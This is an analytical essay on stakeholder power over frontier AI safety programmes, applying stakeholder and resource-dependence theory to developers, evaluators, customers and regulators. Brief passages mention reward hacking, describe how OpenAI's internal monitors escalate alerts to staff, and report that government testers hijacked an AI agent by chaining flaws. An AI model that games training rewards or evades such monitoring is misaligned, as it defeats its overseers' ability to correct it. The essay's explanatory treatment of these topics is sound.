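# Who can withdraw support from AI safety programmes: stakeholder power in AI governance

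## What a frontier AI safety programme is and what it depends on

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies the label "frontier" to systems whose abilities match or slightly exceed the current best, so a model that counts as frontier this year probably won't next year.

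These companies also run safety programmes. A safety programme is the staff, tests, rules, computing time and decision rights that a developer or an outside body devotes to preventing serious, large-scale harm from AI models. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or its developer might no longer be able to shut it down. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, such harm includes any single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

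A frontier AI safety programme needs people to do the testing, computers to do it on, and somebody to accept a delay of a few weeks in releasing a finished product. The developer fully controls only some of the groups that supply these things. Any of those groups might therefore be able to sustain, weaken or stop the programme. Whether a particular group can do so depends on what the programme consists of.

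### The parts inside the company

The most visible part of a safety programme is testing for dangerous capabilities, which means checking both during training and before release whether a model can do particular harmful things. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the dangers they most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The main difficulty is that a model may be able to do more than a given test reveals. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has treated some models as over a danger threshold because it could not show that they were under it. Hurried testing tends to miss dangerous capabilities, which is one reason time matters so much in this work.

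Alignment research is the work of making models behave as their developers intend and respond to human oversight. One of the problems OpenAI gives in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what the training was supposed to teach.

Safeguards limit the damage if a model is dangerous or misaligned anyway. Some guard against misuse by customers, such as automated filters that block requests for help with weapons, and others guard against the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's monitoring system, for instance, starts with lightweight detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. If an alert is among the most serious, the system pages human staff, who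 have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

A safety framework ties these parts together. It is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and according to the research institute GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies followed. The frameworks vary in how much they promise. METR found that all twelve covered safeguards on deployed models, while nine set conditions for halting a release and only eight set conditions for halting development. (METR counted a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since rewritten.)

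These documents began as voluntary promises, and companies can still revise them. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its own policy up to May 2026, and a ninth took effect in July. But California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so the company writes much of the rule that the state then holds it to.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to release a model, and at Anthropic and OpenAI that is ordinarily management. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer (the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy) make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. The board approves changes to the policy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends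 safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

### What keeping one commitment costs

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with a High capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a Critical capability, it commits to having such safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

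In 2026 OpenAI had to act on the Critical commitment for the first time. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it would slow development until the right safeguards existed (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had concluded that the model, given the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released Astra with added protections against harmful cyber activity (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

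The release came 27 days after the announced slowdown. The true delay could be longer or shorter, because OpenAI had given no clear release date beforehand. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing time of the work being monitored. The company also described "great cost and delays to frontier research" from moving its experiments into more secure environments, with some experiments paused in the meantime.

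Safety measures also had a cost in sales. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI planned to restrict the model's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, so some would-be buyers couldn't get them. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might mistakenly flag other users' legitimate work, so some customers could expect interruptions.

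The framework only partly explains OpenAI's response. The company was also reacting to a July security breach involving its models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It concluded from the breach that isolated test environments alone could not contain its strongest systems, and it would probably have spent much of the money on security even without a Critical threshold. Still, the episode gives a fair idea of what a serious commitment requires: the company spent weeks on it, used a noticeable share of its computing capacity and held back some of the product's most marketable features.

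### The part outside the company

Outside organisations do some of the safety work alongside developers. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models and examine the developers' own evidence. Government institutes, mainly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, do similar work. University groups and nonprofits, many of which depend on grants, study alignment and develop new tests.

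Outsiders have found flaws that a company missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI's staff at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack succeeded about half the time.

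CAISI could do this because OpenAI had given it early access under a voluntary agreement. Independent evaluators are in much the same position. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* makes clear that companies provide the access and free usage. The exceptions on METR's list are Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which it was able to assess without company involvement because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

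The developer of a closed model sets the terms of outside access, and these can be restrictive. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) would work inside the company. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI could approve each team member and choose which employees they spoke to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but pointed out that it fell well short of the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman had pledged in September. None of the four projects would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

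The evaluators got something in return for accepting these limits. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. A determined company could probably still hide a good deal under such terms, but people would be more likely to notice that it was withholding something.

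### What a programme needs, and from whom

Across the inside and outside parts, the same seven inputs keep coming up.

| Input | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Researchers and engineers, who can usually find work elsewhere |
| Computing time | The developer's management, out of capacity that chipmakers and cloud companies sell it |
| Money | Customers and investors for the developer; donors and governments for many outside groups |
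| Access to models | The developer, unless it has published the weights |
| Delay before release | The executives who decide on release, under pressure from customers, investors and rivals |
| Legal permission | Legislatures, regulators and courts |
| Public acceptance | The general public, as users and as voters |

Staff are harder to replace than they appear in the table. Narayanan and colleagues examined five proposals for governing AI, from a company, civil society groups, academics, a state legislature and members of Congress. Most relied on skilled people and sound processes, but they differed on which techniques reduce risk most effectively. Where methods are unsettled, a company can't simply give new recruits a manual, and much depends on the judgement of the people doing the work.

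Safety work competes with the product most directly for computing time and time before release. A chip running a safety test cannot also be training the next model or serving a customer. Both kinds of time are also easy to cut quietly. OpenAI once pledged at least 20% of its computing resources to safety (a much broader promise than the 20% monitoring overhead above). The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at the company, said it had not kept the pledge, although Altman later reaffirmed it. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, citing the Financial Times, reported that evaluators had been given six months for GPT-4 but were now getting days. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests on nearly finished models. A cut from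 six months to under a week is hard to explain by efficiency alone.

### Support, withdrawal and veto

Support here means continuing to supply something that a programme or its developer needs. It doesn't have to be deliberate. Someone who pays for a chatbot to draft emails helps fund tests of its bioweapons knowledge, probably without ever having heard of them.

Withdrawal means no longer supplying that thing, as when an engineer resigns, a customer cancels, or a government institute ends a testing agreement. The harm depends on how badly the recipient needed the thing and how easily it can find a substitute.

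A veto holder is a person or body that must agree before a decision can change. Unlike the power to withdraw support, a veto comes from a rule and doesn't depend on the holder supplying anything. Anthropic, for example, needs approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, when it selects outside reviewers for its risk reports. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto over releases, because the leadership can reject its advice. Its members could withdraw their support by resigning in protest, but the release could still go ahead.

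### Supporting the company is not the same as supporting its safety work

"Stopping" an AI company can mean ending the developer's business, ending or weakening its safety programme, or halting one dangerous project. People often conflate these outcomes, but they require different kinds of power, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the others.

Only a severe loss of revenue, capital or chips would put the company out of business. Its in-house safety programme would end too, because the company pays the staff and owns the models they test. The dangerous project might continue, however, because a buyer could acquire the model weights and hire the engineers. Nothing guarantees that the buyer would keep the safety team.

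Weakening the safety programme takes far less, and the business can carry on regardless. City AM put OpenAI's value at $300 billion in the same report that described the shrinking test times. A weaker programme might even help sales in the short run, because testing and review delay releases. California's statute sets a limit, since a large developer that abandoned its framework would be breaking the law. But that limit is only as demanding as the framework, and a company can comply with a modest framework with few staff.

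A company can halt a project and keep both its business and its safety programme intact. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and went on operating. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's requirements slow releases, and describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use and again before public release. Such a halt depends on a working safety programme, because somebody has to run the test that the model fails. Anyone who mainly wants to stop dangerous projects therefore has a reason to want good safety staff at a company they otherwise distrust.

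The same group can also support a safety programme and put pressure on it at the same time. Customers are the clearest case. Their money pays for the evaluators, but their impatience for the next model means each week of evaluation costs the company more. Investors are in a similar position. Anthropic concedes in its own policy that safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A customer who renews a contract supports the company, but whether the renewal also supports the safety programme depends on what the company does with the money and whether the customer would have accepted a later release.

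## Who counts as a stakeholder

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute, which advised companies on planning, brought the word "stakeholder" into management in a 1963 internal memo. They defined stakeholders as "those groups without whose support the organization would cease to exist", and listed shareowners, employees, customers, suppliers, lenders and society. According to *Strategic Management* (Freeman, 1984), which made the term popular, executives had to understand what these groups needed in order to set objectives the groups would support. The institute therefore developed measures of each group's satisfaction, so that a company could adjust its plans before any group withdrew its support.

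The definition is clear, but the groups on the list don't always meet it. Freeman asked whether a firm without debt needs lenders, and whether a privately owned specialty steel firm needs "society" to survive. Which groups are necessary depends on the firm and its circumstances.

Freeman and Reed (1983), in *Stockholders and Stakeholders*, found the memo both too general and too exclusive. "Customers" is too coarse a category to plan around, and hostile groups don't appear on the list at all. They proposed two senses instead:

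- **Narrow:** a group or individual "on which the organization is dependent for its continued survival". Their examples include employees, customer segments, shareowners, certain suppliers and key government agencies.
- **Wide:** anyone who can affect whether the organisation achieves its objectives, or whom its pursuit of them affects. This adds competitors, unions, trade associations and protest groups.

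Many executives resisted counting their adversaries as stakeholders, but Freeman based the 1984 book on the wide sense of the term and accepted that some corporations would have to count "terrorist groups". His reason for including people who are affected by a firm but can't influence it was also strategic. Some groups with no influence over firms 20 years earlier had since gained it, largely because firms had ignored the harm they were doing to those groups. On this view, a company should watch the people it affects because they may later be able to affect it.

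Later writers didn't settle on either sense. *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) lists 27 definitions published between 1963 and 1995. One from 1988 goes back to the memo's wording. Several come from Freeman's own work, which defined stakeholders as contract holders in 1990 and as participants in "joint value creation" in 1994. *Stakeholder Theory*, by Phillips, Barney, Freeman and colleagues, still describes the theory's boundaries as contentious. Calling somebody a stakeholder in an AI company therefore tells a reader very little unless the writer says which sense they mean.

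### Influence, claims and risk

The word "stake" causes some of the confusion because it covers two relationships. An influencer can change what an organisation does, while a claimant has a legal or moral claim on it. Mitchell and colleagues collected definitions of "stakeholder", some of which require both relationships and others either one. They argue that a group may have power without a valid claim, or the reverse.

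A party can have influence over a frontier developer without having a claim on it, or a claim without influence. A rival that launches a competing model can shorten the time available for safety tests, but has no right to a say in them. Someone who steals the model's weights also has a great deal of influence but no claim. A person who would die in an attack planned with a model's help has one of the strongest possible moral claims, but probably no influence. A business customer has a claim through its contract and influence because it can cancel that contract.

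In 1994, the management scholar Max Clarkson tried to limit the term "stakeholder" to those who have something to lose. Voluntary stakeholders bear risk because they have put something of value into a firm, such as money or labour. Involuntary stakeholders are people whom the firm's activities put at risk. An AI developer's investors and engineers are voluntary stakeholders, while a person exposed to an engineered virus is an involuntary one.

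Clarkson's test includes people whom the 1963 memo missed, but it can leave out others who have power over a company. A regulator, for example, may have nothing personal at risk and still be able to block a release. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers looking for legitimate claims can overlook this kind of power. The test also stops being narrow when the possible harm is global. Most of a paint factory's involuntary stakeholders live downwind or downstream, but a company whose model could help start a pandemic has involuntary stakeholders everywhere.

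### Removing one group at a time

A thought experiment makes the narrow sense easier to apply. Suppose that one group stops dealing with a frontier developer overnight, and that nobody replaces it for a year. Does the company fail, does its safety programme fail, or do both? (The year is arbitrary, but some period is necessary, since most companies could survive a week without almost anyone.)

| Who disappears | The company | Its safety programme |
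|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researchers | Sells its existing models, but falls behind and may fail | Continues until the money runs short |
| Safety researchers | Probably survives, and may release models sooner | Fails |
| The main chip supplier | Runs on the chips it has, but can't keep up with rivals | Competes with products for scarce computing time |
| One free user | Doesn't notice | Doesn't notice |
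| One person who never uses AI | Doesn't notice | Doesn't notice |

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns general abilities from a very large body of data. Without people who can do it, the developer could still refine and sell its existing models, perhaps for quite a while. But it would struggle to produce a new base model, and a company whose value depends on being near the frontier can't go without one indefinitely. The loss of these people would harm the safety programme later and indirectly, by reducing revenue.

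The order is reversed if safety researchers withdraw their support. Testing and alignment work would stop almost at once, while the chatbot would go on answering questions. The company might well suffer eventually, if an undetected flaw caused a disaster or a regulator found it in breach of its own safety framework, but it could plausibly get through the year. In the narrow sense, then, safety researchers are clearly stakeholders in the safety programme, but it is doubtful whether they are stakeholders in the company that employs them. This counts against the assumption that a developer will look after the people its safety work depends on simply to survive.

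Losing the chip supplier would hurt both. The damage would depend on how many chips were in stock and what management chose to protect.

Whether free users count as stakeholders depends on whether we consider one of them leaving or all of them. One user's departure makes no difference to the company. If every free user left, the company would save on computing but lose many possible subscribers, and investors would probably be alarmed. Freeman and Reed's definition covers any "group or individual", so it doesn't specify which case to test, and an analyst can make free users look essential by treating them as a group or irrelevant by treating them as individuals.

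The person who never uses AI has no purchases to stop or account to cancel, and as a voter contributes only a tiny share of the public acceptance the industry needs. Yet they may have as much to lose as anybody in the table. The narrow sense of "stakeholder" covers only those on whom a frontier developer's survival depends: its staff, investors, paying customers, and some suppliers and officials. It leaves out most of the billions of people an engineered pandemic could threaten.

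### Is everyone a stakeholder?

The wide sense of "stakeholder" includes the non-user again, along with everyone else. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) asks whether everyone is a stakeholder once AI systems face the public, and responds by dividing people into two groups. Primary stakeholders are those whom a system clearly and directly affects, such as parents investigated with the help of a child-welfare algorithm. Secondary stakeholders influence AI systems broadly but have no direct contract with one. Many people are secondary stakeholders only because developers train models on what they post online.

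The study drew on interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. It sets out three conditions for meaningful participation, each depending on the one before: people must know enough to decide, be free to refuse, and be able to shape the outcome. It acknowledges that even informing people is extremely difficult at this scale. Twelve interviews can show what frustrates people in these roles, but not how common those frustrations are. The category of secondary stakeholder also fits some groups much better than others. It suits the Reddit moderators who made more than 8,000 forums private to protest the company's data deals with AI firms, as Ajmani and colleagues recount. Someone who stays offline and only bears the risk has no influence, so doesn't clearly qualify as even a secondary stakeholder.

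*Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) challenges the definition of a stakeholder used in Value-Sensitive Design, an approach to building technology. Under that definition, a stakeholder is anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it, and designers should value every stakeholder's perspective. Suppose a court uses software to predict which defendants will reoffend. The owner of a for-profit prison is a stakeholder because the owner gains when the software predicts too much crime, but a legislator who never uses the software and isn't affected by it is not. The paper imagines a legitimately elected alien who lives light-years away and doesn't care what happens on Earth, to rule out the objection that the software affects legislators through their voters.

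Ajmani and colleagues then test a replacement, under which designers should value the views of those to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. They conclude that this excludes the prison owner and includes the legislator. Including the legislator is questionable, because having authority over software isn't the same as being owed something by it. Excluding the prison owner is a bigger problem for frontier AI, because it works only if we set aside, as they do, the basic obligations that a system has to all people, such as protecting their human rights. That seems harmless for a sentencing tool, but for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, the obligation not to get people killed is the one in dispute. Setting it aside excludes non-users as well as the prison owner, while counting it includes everyone. It is probably better to accept that everyone is a stakeholder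 in the wide sense, and to stop using the word to decide who gets a say.

### From "can hurt us" to "ought to be heeded"

Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston distinguished three uses of stakeholder theory in 1995, and *Distinctions in Descriptive and Instrumental Stakeholder Theory* (Egels-Zandén and Sandberg) examines how later researchers adopted them. The descriptive use is to report how companies behave, for example whether an AI developer's managers answer large customers faster than they answer critics. The instrumental use is to test whether attention to stakeholders helps a company reach its usual goals, such as profit or growth. The normative use is to establish what a company owes people. Donaldson and Preston considered the normative use central because, in their view, every stakeholder's interests matter for their own sake.

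A common argument slides from the instrumental use to the normative one:

1. This group can hurt the firm.
2. A firm that wants to succeed must deal with groups that can hurt it.
3. Therefore the firm ought to heed this group.

If "ought" means "would be prudent to", the conclusion may be fine, although dealing with a group might mean defending against it rather than doing what it asks. If "ought" is moral, the argument needs a further premise, that the power to cause harm earns a right to be heeded. Almost nobody believes that about an extortionist. Similarly, a company threatened by terrorists needs a plan for dealing with them but doesn't owe them a say in its decisions. In 1984, Freeman distinguished advice that begins "if you want to manage effectively" from a flat statement that managers ought to talk to their critics, and he was more certain that the conditional kind was relevant.

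Egels-Zandén and Sandberg observe that managers often treat a finding about profits as an instruction about how to run the company, which makes the two easy to confuse. The findings are also too weak to support such an instruction. A 2003 review that they cite found that most studies seemed to link social performance with better financial results, but some found no link and others a negative one.

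In AI safety, the reverse mistake of moving from "this group can't hurt us" to "we owe this group nothing" is probably more dangerous. Removing the non-user doesn't harm the developer, but this doesn't determine whether the developer may expose the non-user to a serious risk. *Triadic Stakeholder Theory Revisited* disputes whether Donaldson and Preston's own three theses are distinct, but accepts that distinct theses can be constructed, which is all the argument above requires.

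### The case for answering to shareholders alone

All of this assumes that managers should consider stakeholders, and many critics say they should not, or not in this way. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives work for a company's owners. In his view, an executive who spends the company's money on a social cause is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to use the proceeds, without a vote. He thought executives should pursue profit within the law and ordinary ethical custom, and leave social policy to governments.

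Some safety spending is easy to defend against this objection because it prevents lawsuits or keeps customers. Spending beyond that is harder to defend to owners who never agreed to it. But investors in Anthropic can read in the company's own policy that safety may conflict with commercial priorities, so they can hardly complain that they weren't warned. Friedman's argument also assumes that governments set adequate limits. That assumption only partly holds where the law mostly holds developers to frameworks they wrote themselves.

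Michael Jensen, a financial economist, objected that giving a manager many objectives amounts to giving them none. A manager can't maximise profit, wages and public safety at once, and one who is supposed to serve everybody can defend almost any decision by pointing to somebody who gained from it. Jensen proposed judging managers by the long-run value of the firm and treating good relations with stakeholders as a means to that end.

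Freeman (2013) replies in *Stakeholder Management and Reputation* that "balancing" stakeholders' interests originally suggested harmony rather than trade-offs. That idea helps when one measure serves several groups, as when better security protects both customers and the public. It doesn't help much when a model is ready to sell but its tests are unfinished. An older idea from the planning theorist Igor Ansoff, whom Freeman criticised, seems more useful here. Ansoff treated social aims as limits on a company's economic objective, and a safety threshold can work the same way. OpenAI's rule against deploying a High-capability model without sufficient safeguards leaves its managers free to pursue revenue within that limit. Someone still has to judge which safeguards are sufficient, so some of Jensen's problem remains. Jensen's single objective also has a gap, because shareholders can lose no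 more than their shares are worth. A disaster that costs the world ten times the company's value would lower the share price no further than one that only bankrupts the company.

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) are sympathetic to stakeholders but pessimistic about corporate promises to them. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, announced that its members would run their companies for the benefit of all stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita surveyed the companies that joined and found that most of the chief executives had signed without seeking their boards' approval, before or after. Most of the companies' governance guidelines still put shareholders first. Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that corporate leaders have strong incentives not to protect stakeholders beyond what serves shareholder value. A general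 promise lets these leaders decide who counts as a stakeholder and whose interests take priority. It also makes them less accountable to shareholders and can delay laws that would protect stakeholders.

Colin Mayer of Oxford University replied that Bebchuk and Tallarita had asked which arrangement is most profitable, when they should have asked which is best for society. They answered that they were asking what is best for society, and had concluded that voluntary stakeholder governance fails by that standard. Their answer seems right as far as it goes, but the Roundtable's statement was a very vague promise. A safety framework can be much more specific about what a company will test and when it will hold a model back, which gives outsiders a better chance of noticing if the company breaks its promise.

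OpenAI's record is mixed. It includes the Astra slowdown, but also a computing pledge that a former safety researcher says the company didn't keep. Where the law holds a developer to its published framework, as California's does, Bebchuk and Tallarita's worry applies mainly to the framework's contents, which the developer's leaders still largely decide.

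## Power as the ability to withhold what others need

Safety researchers could bring most of a developer's safety work to a halt by leaving, while one free user could stop nothing. The usual explanation for differences like this comes from a sociologist, Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*. Emerson objected to the habit of calling somebody powerful without specifying over whom. The same person may dominate one colleague and defer to another, so Emerson treated power as a feature of a relationship. On this account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

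P(A over B) = D(B on A)

The more B wants something A can provide, the more B depends on A. This dependence falls as the thing becomes easier to get elsewhere, so a job offer across the street reduces an employee's dependence on their employer more than one in another country. Emerson specified only the directions of these effects and left the exact formula to later research. A's "power" over B here means how much of B's resistance A could overcome. It can go unnoticed for years because it shows only when A asks for something B doesn't want to give.

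Each party in a relationship usually depends on the other. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, give the example of General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors couldn't easily buy car bodies in volume from anyone else, and Fisher sold most of its output to General Motors. Emerson called the difference between the two parties' power the "power advantage". In a balanced relationship it is zero, but both sides may still be able to make heavy demands.

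Outside evaluators of AI models usually have less power than the developers whose models they test. METR, for example, needs a developer's cooperation to test a closed model, but the developer could release that model without METR's report. METR depends less on developers that publish their models' weights.

Emerson listed four changes that would reduce a power advantage. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger party offers or get it elsewhere. It can also make the stronger party want more of what it offers in return, or cut off the stronger party's alternatives, usually by forming a coalition. A company may easily replace one safety researcher who threatens to resign, but it has nobody to hire if every qualified researcher refuses the job on the same terms.

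Emerson used the term "cost reduction" for cases where the weaker party changes its values so that complying with a demand hurts less. This doesn't correct the imbalance of power, because the weaker party remains just as exposed to the next demand. A safety team that persuades itself a week of testing was always enough has probably done this.

### Critical resources

In 1978 Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied Emerson's idea to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations*. Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, lists three things that determine how much one organisation depends on another: how important the resource is, how much discretion the supplier has over it, and how few alternatives there are. Every company needs electricity, for example, but an electricity company has little discretion because it can't simply refuse to sell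 it.

A resource's importance to an organisation depends partly on its share of everything the organisation uses, and partly on whether the organisation could function without it. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, points out that a resource can be critical even if it accounts for a very small part of total costs. A developer probably spends very little on people who can test a model's knowledge of bioweapons compared with what it spends on chips, but its safety programme can't do without these testers.

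Pfeffer and Salancik also described how organisations respond to pressure. Complying is risky because one successful demand leads others to expect that the next will succeed too. An organisation can instead look for new suppliers, control what outsiders know, or define the criteria they use to judge whether it has complied. A developer that writes its own safety framework is well placed to define those criteria. According to Davis and Cobb, the theory advises managers to reduce dependence by the least constraining means available, preferring a second supplier to an alliance, and an alliance to a seat on the board or a merger.

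Nienhüser reviewed the research and judged the theory well confirmed. In a study of Israeli managers, those whose companies sold more to the state were more willing to meet hypothetical demands from it. Another study found that company founders who relied on "irreplaceable" employees recruited more people with suitable skills and used benefits to keep the original employees. Employers will probably try similar ways to reduce their dependence on safety researchers who are hard to replace today.

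Davis and Cobb are more cautious, because much of the early evidence on mergers and shared directors compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for the companies in them. One result seemed to show competitors sharing directors, which US law has banned since 1914. Jaquette, who mostly recommends the theory as a guide to careers, admits that it led to bad advice for people who weren't white men, because it leaves out the power attached to social categories. Dependence probably makes compliance more likely, but none of this research gives a figure that anyone could apply to an AI company.

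### Force, money and esteem

In 1964, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni classified power by the kind of resource it relies on, and Mitchell and colleagues applied his classification to stakeholders. Coercive power relies on force, violence or physical restraint. Utilitarian power relies on goods, services and the money to buy them. Normative power relies on symbols, such as prestige, esteem and acceptance.

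A customer's power over an AI developer is utilitarian. The research community has some normative power, at least over scientists who care what their peers think of their employer. Coercive power fits dependence theory less well. Police who lock a data centre could be said to withhold permission to operate, but a burglar, who has no permission to give, could lock it too. A government that withdraws a licence uses both kinds of power, because it withholds something the developer needs and can enforce the refusal.

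### Withholding and attaching conditions

Emerson's equation concerns how much power a party has. In 1999 the management researcher Jeff Frooman asked how stakeholders would use theirs. According to the summary in *Stakeholder Influence*, Frooman distinguished withholding strategies, which cut off a resource, from usage strategies, which continue the supply but attach conditions to it. A stakeholder can use either one directly, or indirectly through an ally on whom the firm depends. Frooman predicted the choice from who needs whom:

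| | The firm needs the stakeholder | The firm doesn't need the stakeholder |
|---|---|---|
| The stakeholder doesn't need the firm | Direct withholding | Indirect withholding |
| The stakeholder needs the firm | Direct usage | Indirect usage |

A stakeholder that needs the firm would hurt itself by withdrawing support, so it tries to change the terms instead. If the firm doesn't need the stakeholder, the stakeholder has no bargaining power and has to find another party that the firm does need.

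Frooman's main example was a campaign against tuna companies when the nets used to catch their fish were killing more than 100,000 dolphins a year. In January 1988 the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, called for a boycott of StarKist. The major television networks showed the Institute's video of dolphins dying in the nets. Although StarKist didn't need the Institute, it needed the customers the Institute was asking to boycott it. In 1990 StarKist and two competitors agreed to stop buying fish caught with these nets.

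The Institute used an indirect withholding strategy, while the consumers who joined the boycott withheld directly. StarKist then adopted a direct usage strategy towards its suppliers by continuing to buy their tuna on condition that they gave up the nets.

A campaign group that has no dealings with an AI developer is in much the same position as the Institute. Apollo Research's arrangement with OpenAI looks more like direct usage. Apollo needs access to the models, and its assessments come with terms on what it may publish. (This assumes that OpenAI needs credible outside assessments at all. If it doesn't, Frooman would expect Apollo to need an ally.)

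An ally may also need allies of its own. Zietsma and Winn (2008), in *Building Chains and Directing Flows*, studied a 24-year conflict over clearcut logging in British Columbia, using 69 interviews and about 5,000 newspaper articles. Early blockades had little effect on the largest forest company, MacMillan Bloedel, which could get court injunctions against them. Zietsma and Winn found that campaigners built "influence chains". For example, a group might win over the public, then use public opinion to press retailers, who would press their suppliers. The companies tried to reverse the pressure by turning the intermediaries against the campaigners. In 1998, after about 15 years as the campaigners' main target, MacMillan Bloedel announced that it would phase out clearcutting. A campaign that long might change how an AI developer works, but it would not help to stop a release three weeks away.

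### How well the predictions hold up

For *Stakeholder Influence Strategies* (2005), Hendry interviewed 28 representatives of four environmental organisations, including Greenpeace and the Union of Concerned Scientists, to test six propositions drawn from Frooman's model. All six received some support, but Hendry found the model too simple to describe the groups' strategies and alliances, and developed a different one from the interviews. These four organisations are large and well known, so they may have options that a local group lacks.

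Frooman and Murrell (2005) gave environmental leaders a series of hypothetical cases. Demographic variables seemed to set the range of strategies a stakeholder would consider, and structural variables then narrowed the choice within that range. If that is right, an analyst who knows only who depends on whom will sometimes predict a strategy that the group would not consider.

The model did worse in Taiwan, where Philip Tsai and colleagues applied Frooman's categories to 18 firms, nine of them multinationals, that had recently cut their workforces. They found that dependence alone couldn't explain how employees responded. Institutional factors affected how the firms carried out the cuts, which changed employees' reactions.

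The researchers therefore added legitimacy to the model, meaning roughly whether people regard the firm's decision as proper. *Labor union negotiations* (Tsai and Shih, 2013) explains that the revised model predicts that a union whose members the firm needs may strike against an illegitimate decision but will negotiate over a legitimate one. Most of the unions negotiated directly with firms that were willing to talk. *The conditioning effect of institutional legitimacy on stakeholder influence strategy* (Tsai, Yeh and Wu, 2016) later found the same preference for negotiation and attributed it to factors such as legal requirements and social expectations.

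A sample of eighteen firms is too small to show how much law and custom matter compared with dependence. But it gives reason to expect that two groups of AI workers with equally scarce skills would behave differently if only one had a union and an established way of negotiating.

### When a threat is worth giving in to

In a hypothetical case, a large customer tells an AI developer that it will cancel its contract unless the developer shortens the tests on its next model. Losing the customer would cost the developer $40 million. Giving in would cost it $10 million, mostly because a less thoroughly tested model is more likely to cause an expensive failure. The developer isn't sure whether the customer means it.

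If p is the probability that the customer would carry out the threat, then refusing has an expected cost of 40p. A developer that wants only to minimise its expected costs should give in when

40p > 10

which means when p is above 0.25. If p is 0.2, refusing costs 8 on average and the developer should refuse. If p is 0.5, refusing costs 20 and it should give in.

If the developer could recover 60% of the loss by selling the freed computing capacity to somebody else, the loss would fall to 16 and the threshold would rise to 0.625. If it could recover 75%, the loss would be 10, and even a certain cancellation would be no worse than giving in. In general, if the developer can recover a share r of the loss, the threshold is 10 / (40 × (1 − r)).

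The customer's own dependence also affects p. A customer that has built its products around the developer's model would find it expensive to leave, so the developer has good reason to doubt the threat. If giving in would encourage further demands, the developer should add their expected cost to the cost of giving in. An expected cost of 5 would raise the original threshold from 0.25 to 0.375.

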